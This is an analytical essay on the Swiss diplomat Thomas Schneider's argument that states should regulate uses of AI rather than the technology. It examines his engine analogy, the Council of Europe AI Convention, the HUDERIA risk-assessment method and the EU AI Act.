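# Thomas Schneider's case for regulating uses of AI rather than the technology

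## Who Thomas Schneider is and what he means by regulating applications

Thomas Schneider is a Swiss diplomat who spent two years chairing the negotiation of the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024. He supports regulation, but argues that states should regulate applications of AI rather than AI as one technology. An application is an AI system used for a particular purpose in a particular setting, such as sorting job applicants. He likes to introduce the idea by comparing AI with engines. He thinks lawmakers should judge applications by existing human rights law and expect to revise the rules as people find new uses.

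### From internet governance to AI

Schneider works for the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM, or BAKOM in German), which is unrelated to the British regulator Ofcom. RegHorizon's speaker biography, *Thomas Schneider*, lists him as Ambassador and Director of International Affairs, while *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider, 2026) lists him as Vice-Director and Co-Director of International Relations. According to RegHorizon, he leads the Swiss delegations on digital policy at bodies including the United Nations, the OECD and the Council of Europe.

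He worked on internet governance before he worked on AI. From 2014 to 2017 he chaired the committee through which governments advise ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. As chair, he negotiated a compromise among governments over the end of the United States' special oversight role. He then sat on the bureau of the Council of Europe's first AI committee, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which studied from 2019 to 2021 whether a treaty was feasible.

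Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), had the job of writing one. Schneider chaired it from April 2022, according to Swissinfo's *AI regulation*. By December 2024, the treaty was finished and he was vice-chair. The CAI's mandate expired at the end of 2025, and a broader body, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), took over its work. In April 2026, CDNET elected Mario Hernández Ramos as chair and Schneider as vice-chair, according to the Council of Europe's *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026).

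### The treaty and where it stands

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. It was founded in 1949 to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (hereafter "the Convention"), names the same three aims in its full title. Schneider calls it the Vilnius Convention, after the city where it opened for signature.

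The treaty is a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves each state wide discretion over how to carry them out. It still binds the states that ratify it, but an ordinary convention would impose fairly concrete obligations and give rights to people or companies. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice of a framework convention to CAHAI's feasibility study of December 2020, which gave three reasons: detailed duties for AI might be premature, more states would agree to be bound, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The preamble leaves room for further instruments on specific issues.

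These reasons sound much like Schneider's own arguments, but the study appeared more than a year before he became chair. The Committee of Ministers, the organisation's governing body, then instructed the CAI to write a framework convention that would be "conducive to innovation". Schneider had sat on CAHAI's bureau and may have helped make the choice that he later inherited as chair of the CAI.

The negotiators finished in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May. The Convention opened for signature on 5 September, when nine states and the European Union signed. Under Article 30 of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify the Convention before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period.

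The Convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The Convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. If all four arrived in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027. Claims that it was in force in 2025 are wrong, because no signatory had ratified it by then.

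### What a rule can attach to

Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to it. One customer uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Another builds a video game whose characters improvise their lines.

A rule on the technology applies to the model itself. It might require the developer of any model above a certain size to test and register it before selling access. The developer would have the same duty whether the model ended up in the hiring tool, the game or neither.

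A rule on the application covers the ranking of applicants. It binds the firm that sells the hiring tool and the employers who use it, but not the game studio. If the firm replaces the language model with a cruder scoring program, a well-drafted rule still applies, because a wrongly rejected applicant loses the same job either way.

The choice between regulating the technology and regulating its applications therefore determines who has to act and when. A rule on the technology can apply before anyone knows what a model will be used for, while a rule on applications applies only once someone has chosen a use. That delay is an advantage if most uses are harmless. It is a drawback if the problem is in the model itself, because developers can build a general-purpose model into many different applications, and its defects will carry over into all of them.

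The Convention mostly regulates applications. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) states that the treaty is not meant to regulate "artificial intelligence technologies as such". The report is a guide to what the drafters intended, but it has no authority to settle what the treaty means. The treaty covers activities that have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, regardless of the model's size or design.

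But the text also covers what happens before and after an AI system is used. It refers throughout to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, and the drafters' examples run from planning and data collection through model building to retirement. Research on systems that nobody can use yet is excluded, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights. Once a developer makes the system available, its design and development should in principle comply as well. If the hiring tool turned out to reject women because of its training data, a state would have to address how the developer put the data together as well as the employer's conduct. Regulating an application, in this version, can therefore include tracing a harm back to the people who built the system.

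### Technology-neutral, risk-based, sectoral

People often confuse three other descriptions of AI rules with this one and with each other, but a rule can fit one without fitting the rest.

A technology-neutral rule applies whatever technique produces the effect. Laws against discrimination are the standard example. An employer who rejects women because they are women breaks the law whether a manager, a spreadsheet or a neural network made the selection. Such a law is not risk-based, because it is equally strict however likely harm is, and it is not sectoral if it covers every sector.

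A risk-based rule imposes stricter duties where harm is more likely or more severe. Article 1(2) of the Convention requires states to take measures that are "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of adverse impacts. The explanatory report adds that states should fit these measures to "specific spheres, activities and contexts", so the setting matters as well as the size of the risk. A law that grades duties this way can still apply only to AI, which makes it risk-based but not technology-neutral.

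Sectoral rules cover one field, such as health or transport, while horizontal rules cover all fields. A rule that every AI system for reading X-rays must keep a log of its results would be sectoral, but neither technology-neutral nor risk-based. It would not apply to older software or to a doctor working unaided, and it would require the same log for a sprained wrist as for a suspected tumour. A sectoral regulator can still be technology-neutral. Digital Watch's *UK Ofcom sets out AI safety and innovation strategy* reports that the British regulator Ofcom describes its approach to the communications industries as technology-neutral.

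"Horizontal" has a different meaning in Article 1(2) of the Convention, where "horizontal measures" are those that apply "irrespective of the type of technology used". The explanatory report gives non-discrimination and data protection law as examples. This meaning is closer to what most people call technology-neutral.

The Convention itself is also neutral only between kinds of AI, not between AI and everything else. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, because the drafters wanted to set such systems apart from simpler software that only follows rules people have written. Cybil Portal's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is therefore hasty in calling the Convention "essentially" technology-neutral. The Convention does, however, allow states to meet their obligations through fully technology-neutral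 laws.

The Convention is usually compared with the European Union's AI Act, also of 2024. The Act is a horizontal law, covering AI in all fields, but it mostly sorts systems by use, so it is not mainly the kind of technology-based law that Schneider argues against. It bans some practices outright, places heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses that includes recruitment, and requires disclosure in certain other cases. The main exception is a set of duties for developers of general-purpose models, which apply whatever the model is later used for. Stoyanova points out that the Act, unlike the Convention, is inspired by product-safety law. The Convention also has no fixed risk categories. Stoyanova attributes this to the treaty's greater abstraction and argues that it does not make the obligations weaker.

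The two instruments are compatible. In its declaration on ratifying the Convention, the EU committed to applying the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act. The EU, the only ratifier so far, will therefore implement Schneider's treaty largely through a single AI statute for all fields. The Convention permits this, and it also permits a state to rely on older laws and amend them field by field.

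### How far the speeches can be trusted

Schneider has made his case mostly in speeches and panel discussions, and much of the record is rough. His remarks at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting, in December 2024 survive as live captions. In IGF's *Towards a global, risk-adaptive AI governance framework* (2024), the captions give the name of his own organisation, the Council of Europe, as the "counsel of Europe". The captions of another session that year, IGF's *AI Governance We Want* (2024), carry a notice that they may be incomplete or inaccurate. The only record of a European meeting six months earlier is a machine transcript, EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), with a disclaimer that its accuracy cannot be guaranteed.

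Small errors of this kind are easy to spot when they produce nonsense, but harder to spot in numbers. Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, a report on his keynote at the Delhi AI summit of February 2026, quotes Schneider as saying he led negotiations "among 55 countries". The Council of Europe's 46 members and the 11 other states named in the explanatory report make 57. He may have misremembered or counted only the states that attended, or the software may have transcribed the number wrongly. His written statement from Delhi and his published interview with the Swiss engineering academy, SATW's *Geneva as a stage*, are safer sources for his exact wording. The captions are good enough for the general sense of an argument, especially one he makes more than once.

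It is also hard to tell for whom Schneider is speaking. During the negotiations he told Swissinfo that he acted as a moderator and service provider and was not allowed to express his opinion. The Swiss delegation meanwhile took its own position, notably in the dispute over private companies. Some participants doubted that he kept the roles apart. According to a report by the news site Euractiv, relayed by Swissinfo, unnamed sources accused the chair and the secretariat of favouring the arguments of the United States and other observers. Schneider called this unfair and said that all sides accused him of neglecting their position.

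The written record cannot settle the matter because the drafting sessions were confidential, and Stoyanova found that the public documents from the plenary meetings reveal nothing about what individual states wanted.

The central idea is also not his alone. In *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Juncher (2024), speaking as a director of the Council of Europe, told a conference that the problems do not come from "the technology per se" but from how and where people develop and use it. Schneider may be repeating the Council's position when he makes the same point, or the Council may have adopted it from him. It is hard to tell which from his present post, because CDNET's official tasks include promoting signatures and ratifications of the Convention.

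Schneider has made this argument in two different roles, which suggests that he probably believes it and was not just instructed to make it. He opened with the engine comparison at the IGF in 2024, where the moderator had asked him about his work as vice-chair of the CAI. According to Digital Watch, he used it again in Delhi in 2026 as the representative of the country that will host the next summit.

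## The comparison with engines and what it leaves out

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Swiss journalists and members of parliament began asking Schneider what to do about AI. He told a European panel in June 2024 that they wanted a "Mr. Digital" and a single law that would solve every problem. Schneider, an economist, compared AI to engines, an older technology that had replaced human and animal labour. According to the machine transcript in Digital Watch's *Innovation and ethical implication* (2024), he pointed out that nobody has set up a UN agency for engines.

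### The argument step by step

He made the comparison at the AI Governance Day of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, in Geneva in May 2024. He repeated it at the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh that December and at the Delhi summit in February 2026. No single speech contains the whole argument, but together they give these steps:

1. The same engine, or a similar one, can power a factory machine, a car, an aircraft or a tank.
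2. The danger therefore depends much more on what the engine powers, and where, than on the engine.
3. Law has developed accordingly. Thousands of technical, legal and social norms deal with the vehicles, their drivers, the roads, liability for faulty parts and the people who might get hurt.
4. AI resembles engines in this respect. Engines automated physical labour and AI automates cognitive labour. An algorithm also usually reaches people as a component of some product, as an engine does.
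5. So states should govern AI through many norms fitted to its uses, and should not expect one law or one institution to do the job.

Schneider mentioned the tank and made the point about components in Riyadh, and he drew the parallel between two kinds of labour in Delhi. He was bluntest in Geneva, where he said that rules "should be about risks and impacts, not the technology itself". The transcript is in Digital Watch's *State of play of major global AI Governance processes* (2024).

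The comparison gives good support to the claim that no single law or institution will be enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, also expects several institutions to share the work, though it adds that some tasks may need new ones. Schneider likewise told the Geneva audience that existing bodies should cooperate better and that gaps might call for additional structures.

The claim that rules should attach to uses follows less easily, because someone could accept that AI needs thousands of norms and still want a few dozen of them to apply to the models themselves. Schneider usually leaves room for this. In Geneva he said that the norms regulate "mostly" the vehicles and machines. But the official report, ITU's *AI Governance Day*, starts quoting him just after that sentence, so its readers see only the unqualified statement that "it's not the engine; it's the function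 of the engine". In the written text of his Delhi statement, Schneider says that norms regulate "not only the engines themselves", which implies that some norms do regulate engines. The transcript of the speech as he gave it, in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), does not include those words.

He also assumes that engine law is a good model. He describes what states did over 200 years without arguing that it went well. Exhaust gases are hard to fit into his argument, because a lorry gives off much the same fumes whether it is carrying bread or gravel. The damage builds up across millions of vehicles that are each fairly harmless, so a rule about any one use would miss most of it.

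### "Graduated and differentiated"

Most governments call their approach to AI risk-based. Schneider told the Riyadh panel that he finds the Convention's phrase, "graduated and differentiated", slightly more exact. Risk runs from low to high, and duties should be graduated to match. But the same algorithm also carries different risks in different fields, and even within a single field such as health. He called this second dimension "horizontal".

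Schneider's clearest example came in June 2024, after a young woman from Armenia asked whether states should ban AI surveillance at borders. He replied that recognising faces or emotions might be a great solution to a medical problem, but the same technique could be a disaster when somebody uses it for another purpose elsewhere.

The second adjective matters when two uses are about equally risky but need different safeguards. Schneider's slides for a Luxembourg conference in November 2024 tie the whole phrase to the severity and probability of harm. If face recognition is riskier at a border than in a clinic, a single scale from low to high can show that. But a tool that reads cancer scans and a tool that assesses asylum claims could both ruin lives. The cancer tool needs clinical testing, while the asylum tool needs to give reasons that a rejected applicant can challenge before a judge.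 A law that classed both as high risk and gave them the same duties would suit neither very well.

### Who decides that a risk is too high

Grading duties by risk only works if someone decides which risks are too high. Schneider thinks countries differ widely on this, and speaking in Riyadh he gave the example of two rivers. On the Mersey in Liverpool, by his account, a metal fence from 1920 warns people away from the water. A second fence, from the 1930s, stands a metre in front of it, and a third was added in the 1950s. In Basel, thousands of people swim in the Rhine in summer, under the bridges and between the cargo ships. He said people would just say no if the government banned it.

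A Swiss member of the audience asked if this called for more education. Schneider agreed, saying that swimmers in Basel want the government to keep the water clean, make sure that everyone learns to swim, and see that the ships' pilots keep to their side.

Schneider's contrasting case is aviation, where passengers cannot fly the plane themselves, so they leave safety to experts and are happy with the same rules everywhere. He expects AI to follow the same pattern. He thinks people will welcome common standards for a system that assists in heart surgery, because they cannot judge it, but will resist them for AI-generated content, where they would rather argue with their neighbours about what is acceptable than have a government tell them. He had already said at EuroDIG that in Switzerland it would be impossible for the state to tell the media what is right or wrong.

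This prediction mixes two explanations. In Riyadh, Schneider said that rules converge where people cannot judge for themselves. In Geneva and Delhi, he said they converge where an activity crosses borders. Planes need common rules because those from everywhere have to land on the same runway, while the British can go on driving on the left. Flying fits both explanations, but surgery fits only the first, because a patient in Basel relies on the surgeon's judgement but does not need a hospital in Liverpool to follow the same rules. Generated content fits only the second, because a fake video made in one country can reach viewers in another within seconds.

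Schneider himself has said that states will probably have to harmonise more in a digital world, because AI systems and data are much easier to copy and move than engines. That reasoning implies strong pressure for rules on generated content to converge, whatever people would prefer, so his forecast is more convincing about what the public will want than about the law.

Another weakness of the river example is that a swimmer in Basel chooses to get in and bears most of the risk. Neither a job applicant rejected by a ranking tool nor a woman whose face somebody puts into a fake video made such a choice. National habits are a good reason to let people risk their own safety, but not someone else's. Schneider relies on human rights law to limit the risks people may impose on others.

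Melinda Claybaugh, a director of privacy policy at Meta, described a different pattern on the same Riyadh panel. She saw companies and governments moving closer together on safety frameworks for the most advanced models. She said agreement was harder to reach on "bread-and-butter" AI, the everyday systems that make decisions about people or offer them goods and services. If she is right, rules may converge first on the models, which Schneider would mostly prefer not to regulate.

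### Engines that the law treats as engines

Some laws do regulate engines themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies each type of aircraft engine separately from the aircraft, under Part 33 of its regulations. The manufacturer has to show, for instance, that the engine can contain the damage if a blade breaks off. In the EU, Regulation 2016/1628 limits exhaust emissions from engines in excavators, locomotives, river barges and other non-road machines, and requires manufacturers to get official approval for each engine type before selling it.

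These rules refute the unqualified statement in ITU's report, but not the versions in which Schneider says "mostly". He could also point out that the rules are sorted by use. The EU regulation puts barges, locomotives and snowmobiles in separate categories, and lawnmowers don't have to pass the broken-blade test.

The comparison with engines only partly supports Schneider's case. Even when rules for engines differ by use, they require the manufacturer to act before anyone starts using the finished machine. Regulators can work this way because they know roughly where an engine will end up, since a jet engine will not be installed in a lawnmower. But a general-purpose language model can be built into a hiring tool and a video game in the same week, so its developer cannot name the right category in advance.

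### Models that nobody has put to use yet

Claybaugh acknowledged in Riyadh that after Meta released its language model Llama for anyone to download, "we have no idea" how people use it. She concluded that whoever builds an application should deal with its particular risks, and that existing laws, such as those against discrimination in employment, already cover many of them. This is close to Schneider's position. But she had also explained that Meta looks for personal data and copyrighted material before it trains a model, and tests the finished model for safety before release, so a developer can evidently find some dangers without knowing how people will use the model.

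Noura Alhakbani, a vice dean in computing at King Saud University, drew a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. Earlier AI systems did one thing, such as finding a tumour, but the creators of a general model do not really know how it will respond. She therefore wanted regulation to begin with the training data. A baker can leave out an ingredient before mixing a cake, she said, but cannot remove it after baking. She also wanted separate rules for each sector, which is compatible with regulating training data.

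Her cake comparison shows how one defect can end up in many applications. Some models may also be dangerous because of what they can do. If a model can find security holes in software or help to design a pathogen, the danger begins when the wrong person gets a copy, and that person is unlikely to comply with rules on applications. In *Response to "Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI"*, Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the think tank CLTR, agrees with the British government that rules fitted to context have many advantages. But she warns that uses of AI in dual-use research, meaning science that can be used for harm as well as good, may not fit any existing regulator's remit. She also asks the government to consider what progress in general-purpose models means for a context-specific approach. David Marti of Pour Demain, a Swiss organisation that took part in the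 negotiations on the Convention, stresses in *Die KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2024) the need to hold technology companies accountable at the start of the chain.

The EU ran into this problem halfway through writing the AI Act. The original proposal sorted systems by use. Cole (2024) recounts in *AI Regulation and Governance* that lawmakers then changed it fundamentally in response to newly apparent risks and added a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

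Under that chapter, every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model openly can skip some of the documentation, unless the model carries "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

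The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Swisscom's *AI regulation and Governance*. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Under the timetable lawmakers adopted in 2024, the Commission could enforce these duties with fines from August 2026, and developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission, who sat on the Geneva panel with Schneider, said that the Act regulates certain uses and not technology. About a minute later, he described the new AI Office's powers to evaluate general-purpose models and request measures from their developers. The Act's threshold, counted in arithmetic operations, is almost purely a rule on technology. As Schneider would expect, it will be out of date if engineers achieve the same abilities with less computing, which is why the Commission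 has the power to change it.

The United States has also tried a rule on models. Alan Davidson, an assistant secretary of commerce, told the same Geneva panel that the government had started with voluntary commitments from the leading AI companies and followed them with an executive order. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, relying on the Defense Production Act of 1950. It required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not require them to get a licence before release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

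Stricter control over models could hurt people who use them for harmless work. If a government made a developer withdraw a model, those people would lose it along with anyone misusing it. A rule against a dangerous use would leave harmless users alone, but it could stop dangerous users only if someone could identify them.

### What Schneider could answer

Schneider has come close to this objection without answering it. He wrote in his Luxembourg slides that "AI-systems are not engines", and he calls his own analogy "far from perfect" in an essay for Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024), *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, a collection from the London policy institute Chatham House. People can copy AI systems at will and send them across borders almost instantly. The systems can learn, they serve very different purposes, and sometimes even their creators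 do not understand how they produce their results.

He concludes from these differences that the rules must be as agile as the technology. Agile rules may help regulators keep up with AI, but they leave open whether regulators should act before anyone has chosen a use for it.

Schneider writes in the essay that norms should rest "not solely" on a system's technical features and capabilities, which means that capabilities can count for something. He also mentions the AI Act's safeguards for general-purpose systems without objecting to them. But he does not develop either point, and neither his Delhi statement nor his 2026 interview with SATW discusses general-purpose models. A speaker at IGF's *Risk & impact assessment of AI on human rights & democracy* (2024) recalled that a question about such models had already come up at the Council of Europe in early 2021.

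Schneider has been dismissive of the most extreme fears about AI. When the moderator of the June 2024 panel asked why people worry more about the ethics of AI than of social media, he answered that everyone has seen *Terminator*. He blamed the media, politicians and the technology industry for feeding the hype. He may be right about where the fear comes from, but a fear that comes from a film can still be justified. Schurter (2026) reports in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that some Swiss politicians take global AI risks seriously enough to want them at the centre of the Geneva summit.

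Schneider could give a better reply, consistent with his premises, by treating the release of a model as a use. His list in Riyadh included liability rules for car and aircraft parts, so he already accepts duties for people who make components. A developer who offers a model for download or sells access to hospitals is using it for a purpose in a particular setting. The duties might be strict for a download that nobody can recall and lighter for a service that the developer can switch off. This would fit the Convention, which in principle covers a system's design once the developer makes the system available.

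Such a reply would cover the EU's requirement that developers inform companies that build on their models, and probably most testing before release. It doesn't easily cover theft, because a thief can take a model that its developer has never offered to anyone. If Schneider counted storing a model as a use, then everything a developer does would be a use, and the advice to regulate uses would no longer exclude anything.

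Schneider would do better to concede part of his case. His argument depends on the premise that the danger varies with the setting. This is true of the hiring tool, so the rule should apply to its use. It is much less true of a model that could help almost anyone with a copy cause a disaster. For a model like that, the comparison with engines gives regulators no reason to wait for someone to choose a use before regulating it.

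## Existing human rights law as the standard for AI

States that write separate rules for thousands of uses need a common measure of harm, and Schneider takes his from human rights law. In Geneva in May 2024, according to ITU, he said that states had drafted the Convention "not to reinvent the wheel" but to make sure that existing rights and protections for democracy and the rule of law apply when people use AI.

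His reasons are mostly practical. The principles are simple, and each state can fit them into its own legal tradition. National rules will differ, but they will serve the same purposes and can work together across borders, which is what he means by interoperable. European and other states have "shared values, but different ways in implementing them", he told the EuroDIG audience in June 2024. At the same event, David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, compared this to requiring each state to have a cat that catches mice but letting it choose the cat's colour and tail length.

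### New duties without new rights

Article 1 of the Convention sets the aim that activities within the lifecycle of AI systems should be "fully consistent" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 4 requires each state to keep those activities in line with its existing human rights obligations. The Council of Europe states in its explanatory report that no provision is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations. States need only "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a state whose existing laws are sufficient does not have to change them.

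Some of the other duties are new, however, as the explanatory report says in its comments on remedies. Under Article 14, a state must provide accessible and effective remedies when AI leads to a violation of human rights. The Council of Europe's *Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über künstliche Intelligenz und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit*, the German translation of the treaty, limits this duty to remedies that the state's international obligations require and that fit its legal system. The state must also ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented. People affected must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially shaped, and they must have somewhere to complain.

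Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, such as having a person review the decision. Under the same article, states should also try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Each state decides which effects are significant enough to trigger the main duties.

People cannot invoke a right if they do not know that it has been violated. For example, a woman whom a ranking tool rejects because of her sex already has a right not to suffer discrimination, but she may never learn that a tool was used. Schneider's claim is correct about rights, but it understates the importance of the treaty, whose main contribution is its procedures.

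The Netherlands shows why the procedures matter. At the IGF in 2022, a Dutch director of the Council of Europe said tax authorities in his country had used AI to look for fraud in child benefit claims and "got it dramatically wrong". He said some of those affected killed themselves and 1,600 children were taken from their parents. Governments wanted a treaty quickly because of such cases, he said. He added that CAHAI, the committee that studied whether to have one, had found important gaps in existing regulation and asked for new legal principles.

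In February 2020 a court in The Hague used existing human rights law to stop the Dutch government from using SyRI, a different system for detecting welfare fraud. The court relied on the right to private life in the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, and found that the law authorizing SyRI made it too hard for anyone to check how the system worked. The parents in the child benefit scandal had the same right, but for years it did not help them. Both cases support Schneider's view that the rights are adequate and the problem is applying them.

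The decision not to write new rights was also a concession. Mario Hernández Ramos, who led Spain's delegation, said at EuroDIG that some negotiators had wanted a bill of rights for AI. They gave it up because some governments did not want a detailed international law before they had a national one, and would only accept very general principles. In Geneva, Schneider made it sound as if everyone had wanted this from the start.

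Existing law is also a less useful guide to democracy than to human rights. Fairchild recalled that the negotiators understood human rights well, but that things "fell off fairly quickly" when they asked what upholding democracy means, because there was little case law. Article 5 is correspondingly weak, requiring states to take measures that "seek to" protect fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely.

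### What became of the bans

In February 2024, the Italian news agency ANSA reported that the Council of Europe was calling for a global ban on harmful AI practices, from amplifying disinformation to mass surveillance. It attributed this message to Schneider, who was still chairing the talks, and quoted him calling it a "clear signal".

The treaty that states adopted three months later does not ban any practice. Article 16(4) requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters advised states to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, and to review them in case someone finds a way to make the use safer. In the preamble, the signatories oppose the use of AI for repression, including arbitrary surveillance and censorship, but a preamble imposes no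 duties of its own.

ANSA put only the words "clear signal" in quotation marks, so the mention of a global ban may be the agency's summary rather than Schneider's promise. Either way, its readers would have expected more than they got. Article 16(4) suits his view that countries judge risks differently, but it works badly for mass surveillance because the government that runs the cameras also decides whether they are compatible with human rights.

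### HUDERIA step by step

Article 16 also obliges states to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI systems. It says little about how to do this. For that the Council of Europe has HUDERIA, a method for assessing a system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute in London. Schneider went through the steps at the IGF in Riyadh in December 2024, and the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) fills in the details:

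1. **Initial analysis in context.** A team looks at what the system is for, how developers built it and how someone will use it. The team lists the possible harms and rates each by its seriousness, the number of people affected and for how long, how far anyone could undo it, and how likely it is.
2. **Consultation.** The team talks to the people whom the system may affect. Schneider said that this shows whether the first analysis is going in the right direction or missing something.
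3. **Full assessment.** The team works out how each harm could come about, looks for others and rates them all again. Schneider called this "a classical checklist question thing".
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team decides what to do about each harm, who will do it and how affected people can get redress.
5. **Repetition.** The team goes back over its work as the system, its users or the law change.

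His outline matches the published method, but he left out the triage at the end of the first step. The team can stop there if it finds no significant risk, or it can conclude that nobody should build the system, perhaps because an existing process would solve the problem better. Without triage, even low-risk systems such as spam filters would have to go through a full human rights assessment.

Schneider also said the mitigation plan covers what to do when "risks become reality". The published method ranks avoiding harm first, then reducing it, then restoring people to their earlier situation, and finally compensating them. Consultation is optional, although his account makes it sound like a fixed step. Users may also change the order of the steps or adopt only some of them.

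HUDERIA has no legal force, as Schneider said in Riyadh. Two years earlier, the director who described the Dutch scandal had called impact assessment the key element and expected a link between the method and the treaty. The published version is "stand-alone" guidance and, according to its preface, not a means of implementing the Convention. A state can ignore HUDERIA if it meets Article 16 another way. Schneider defends this by arguing that states may be able to harmonise technical norms but not social and cultural expectations about risk, so the method has to leave room for both.

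### An illustration: films and welfare claims

Suppose two organisations use the same scoring model, which learns from past cases and gives each new case a score from 0 to 100. A film service uses it to predict which films a viewer will like. A welfare office uses it to predict which claims are fraudulent, and withholds payment on the highest-scoring claims until someone has investigated them. In both places, the model gets 2 out of 100 cases badly wrong.

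If 200 out of 10,000 film recommendations are bad, 200 people turn off a film after ten minutes, and the initial analysis would probably end there. The analysis might continue for a service that recommends news, because a system that chooses what millions of people read could affect public debate.

Out of 10,000 welfare claims, 200 honest families go without money for weeks. The harm is serious and only partly reversible, since the office can pay what it owes but cannot reverse an eviction. The team therefore proceeds to the consultation, where claimants might explain that people with irregular working hours get high scores because their income changes every month. In the full assessment, the team checks whether this affects some groups, such as single mothers, more than others.

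The best item in the mitigation plan would be to stop using the score to hold back payments and use it only to decide which files a caseworker reads first. If the office insists on holding back money, it could limit the delay to a few days and pay arrears automatically. When parliament changes the rules on who can claim, the old cases become a poor guide to new ones and the team has to start again. Under Article 14, a claimant should also be able to get enough information to challenge a refusal based on the score, whatever the office does about HUDERIA.

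The example supports Schneider's case for regulating uses. But if a private bank used the same model to refuse loans, the Convention's detailed duties would not automatically apply, even though a family could suffer just as much.

### The dispute over companies

Human rights treaties mainly bind states. According to Swissinfo, the governments of the United States, Canada, Japan and Britain argued in early 2024 that such treaties traditionally protect citizens from the state, not from private individuals. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American think tank that followed the talks from the beginning, replied that with AI "private companies pose the greatest threat".

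The governments' argument is weaker than it sounds because the European Court of Human Rights has held since the 1980s that states must also protect people from some abuses by private parties. A treaty that applies existing rights to AI should therefore cover companies in some way, at least in Europe.

Before the final round, the negotiators had two options. The "opt-out" would bind states for both the public and the private sector, but let a state exempt companies temporarily, with a review after a few years. The EU and civil society groups preferred this option. The "opt-in" would cover only the public sector unless a state chose to extend it, and states would only "seek to ensure" adequate measures for companies. The United States and the Swiss delegation wanted the opt-in. American lobby groups had written to Secretary of State Antony Blinken in January to warn against any binding standards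 for private industry.

More than 90 organisations and academics signed an open letter asking the negotiators to include both the public and private sectors. One of them, the Zurich political scientist Karsten Donnay, said "we either include everyone or no one". Schneider told ANSA that the question was how far a treaty could oblige states to regulate companies and how much it should leave to the states' discretion. He pointed out that the Convention, unlike the EU's AI Act, is addressed only to states.

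The compromise is in Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Convention. Under paragraph 1(a), each state must apply the whole Convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, so a contractor that scored claims for the welfare office would be covered. For all other companies, paragraph 1(b) requires each state to "address risks and impacts" in line with the Convention's object and purpose. The state must declare whether it will do this by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

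This is firmer than the opt-in, because a state must take some measures that cover companies. But the explanatory report allows the other measures to be administrative or even voluntary. The drafters expect states that choose them to develop their approach over time, but there is no deadline, and the review that the opt-out would have brought is gone. On the main question, each state can still decide not to hold companies to the same standards as public authorities.

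The first declarations show how wide the choice is. The EU chose to apply the chapters to companies through the AI Act, and its declaration to the Council of Europe adds that other EU laws may contribute. Ukraine, which signed in May 2025, declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" without naming any. A bank customer in France can look up the rules that are supposed to protect her, but one in Kyiv cannot find out from Ukraine's declaration which rules will protect him. Switzerland signed without a declaration and can still make one when it ratifies.

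Even the EU's approach may leave gaps. Angela Müller, who spoke for the open letter, told Democracy Technologies that the AI Act concentrates on what providers can do at the technical level. She doubted that this could fully protect human rights, because harm depends heavily on how and where people use a system. Müller criticized the draft treaty, but on this point she agrees with Schneider's central premise.

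Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked at EuroDIG what a binding treaty adds if states may carry it out through self-regulation by companies. Fairchild answered that an incomplete treaty is better than none, and that states could add protocols later. Schneider answered that the Convention is clear about "the what" and leaves states options in "the how". His description fits the public sector, but for companies even the "what" is vague, because one state can fulfil a paragraph with a detailed statute and another can fulfil the same paragraph with a voluntary code.

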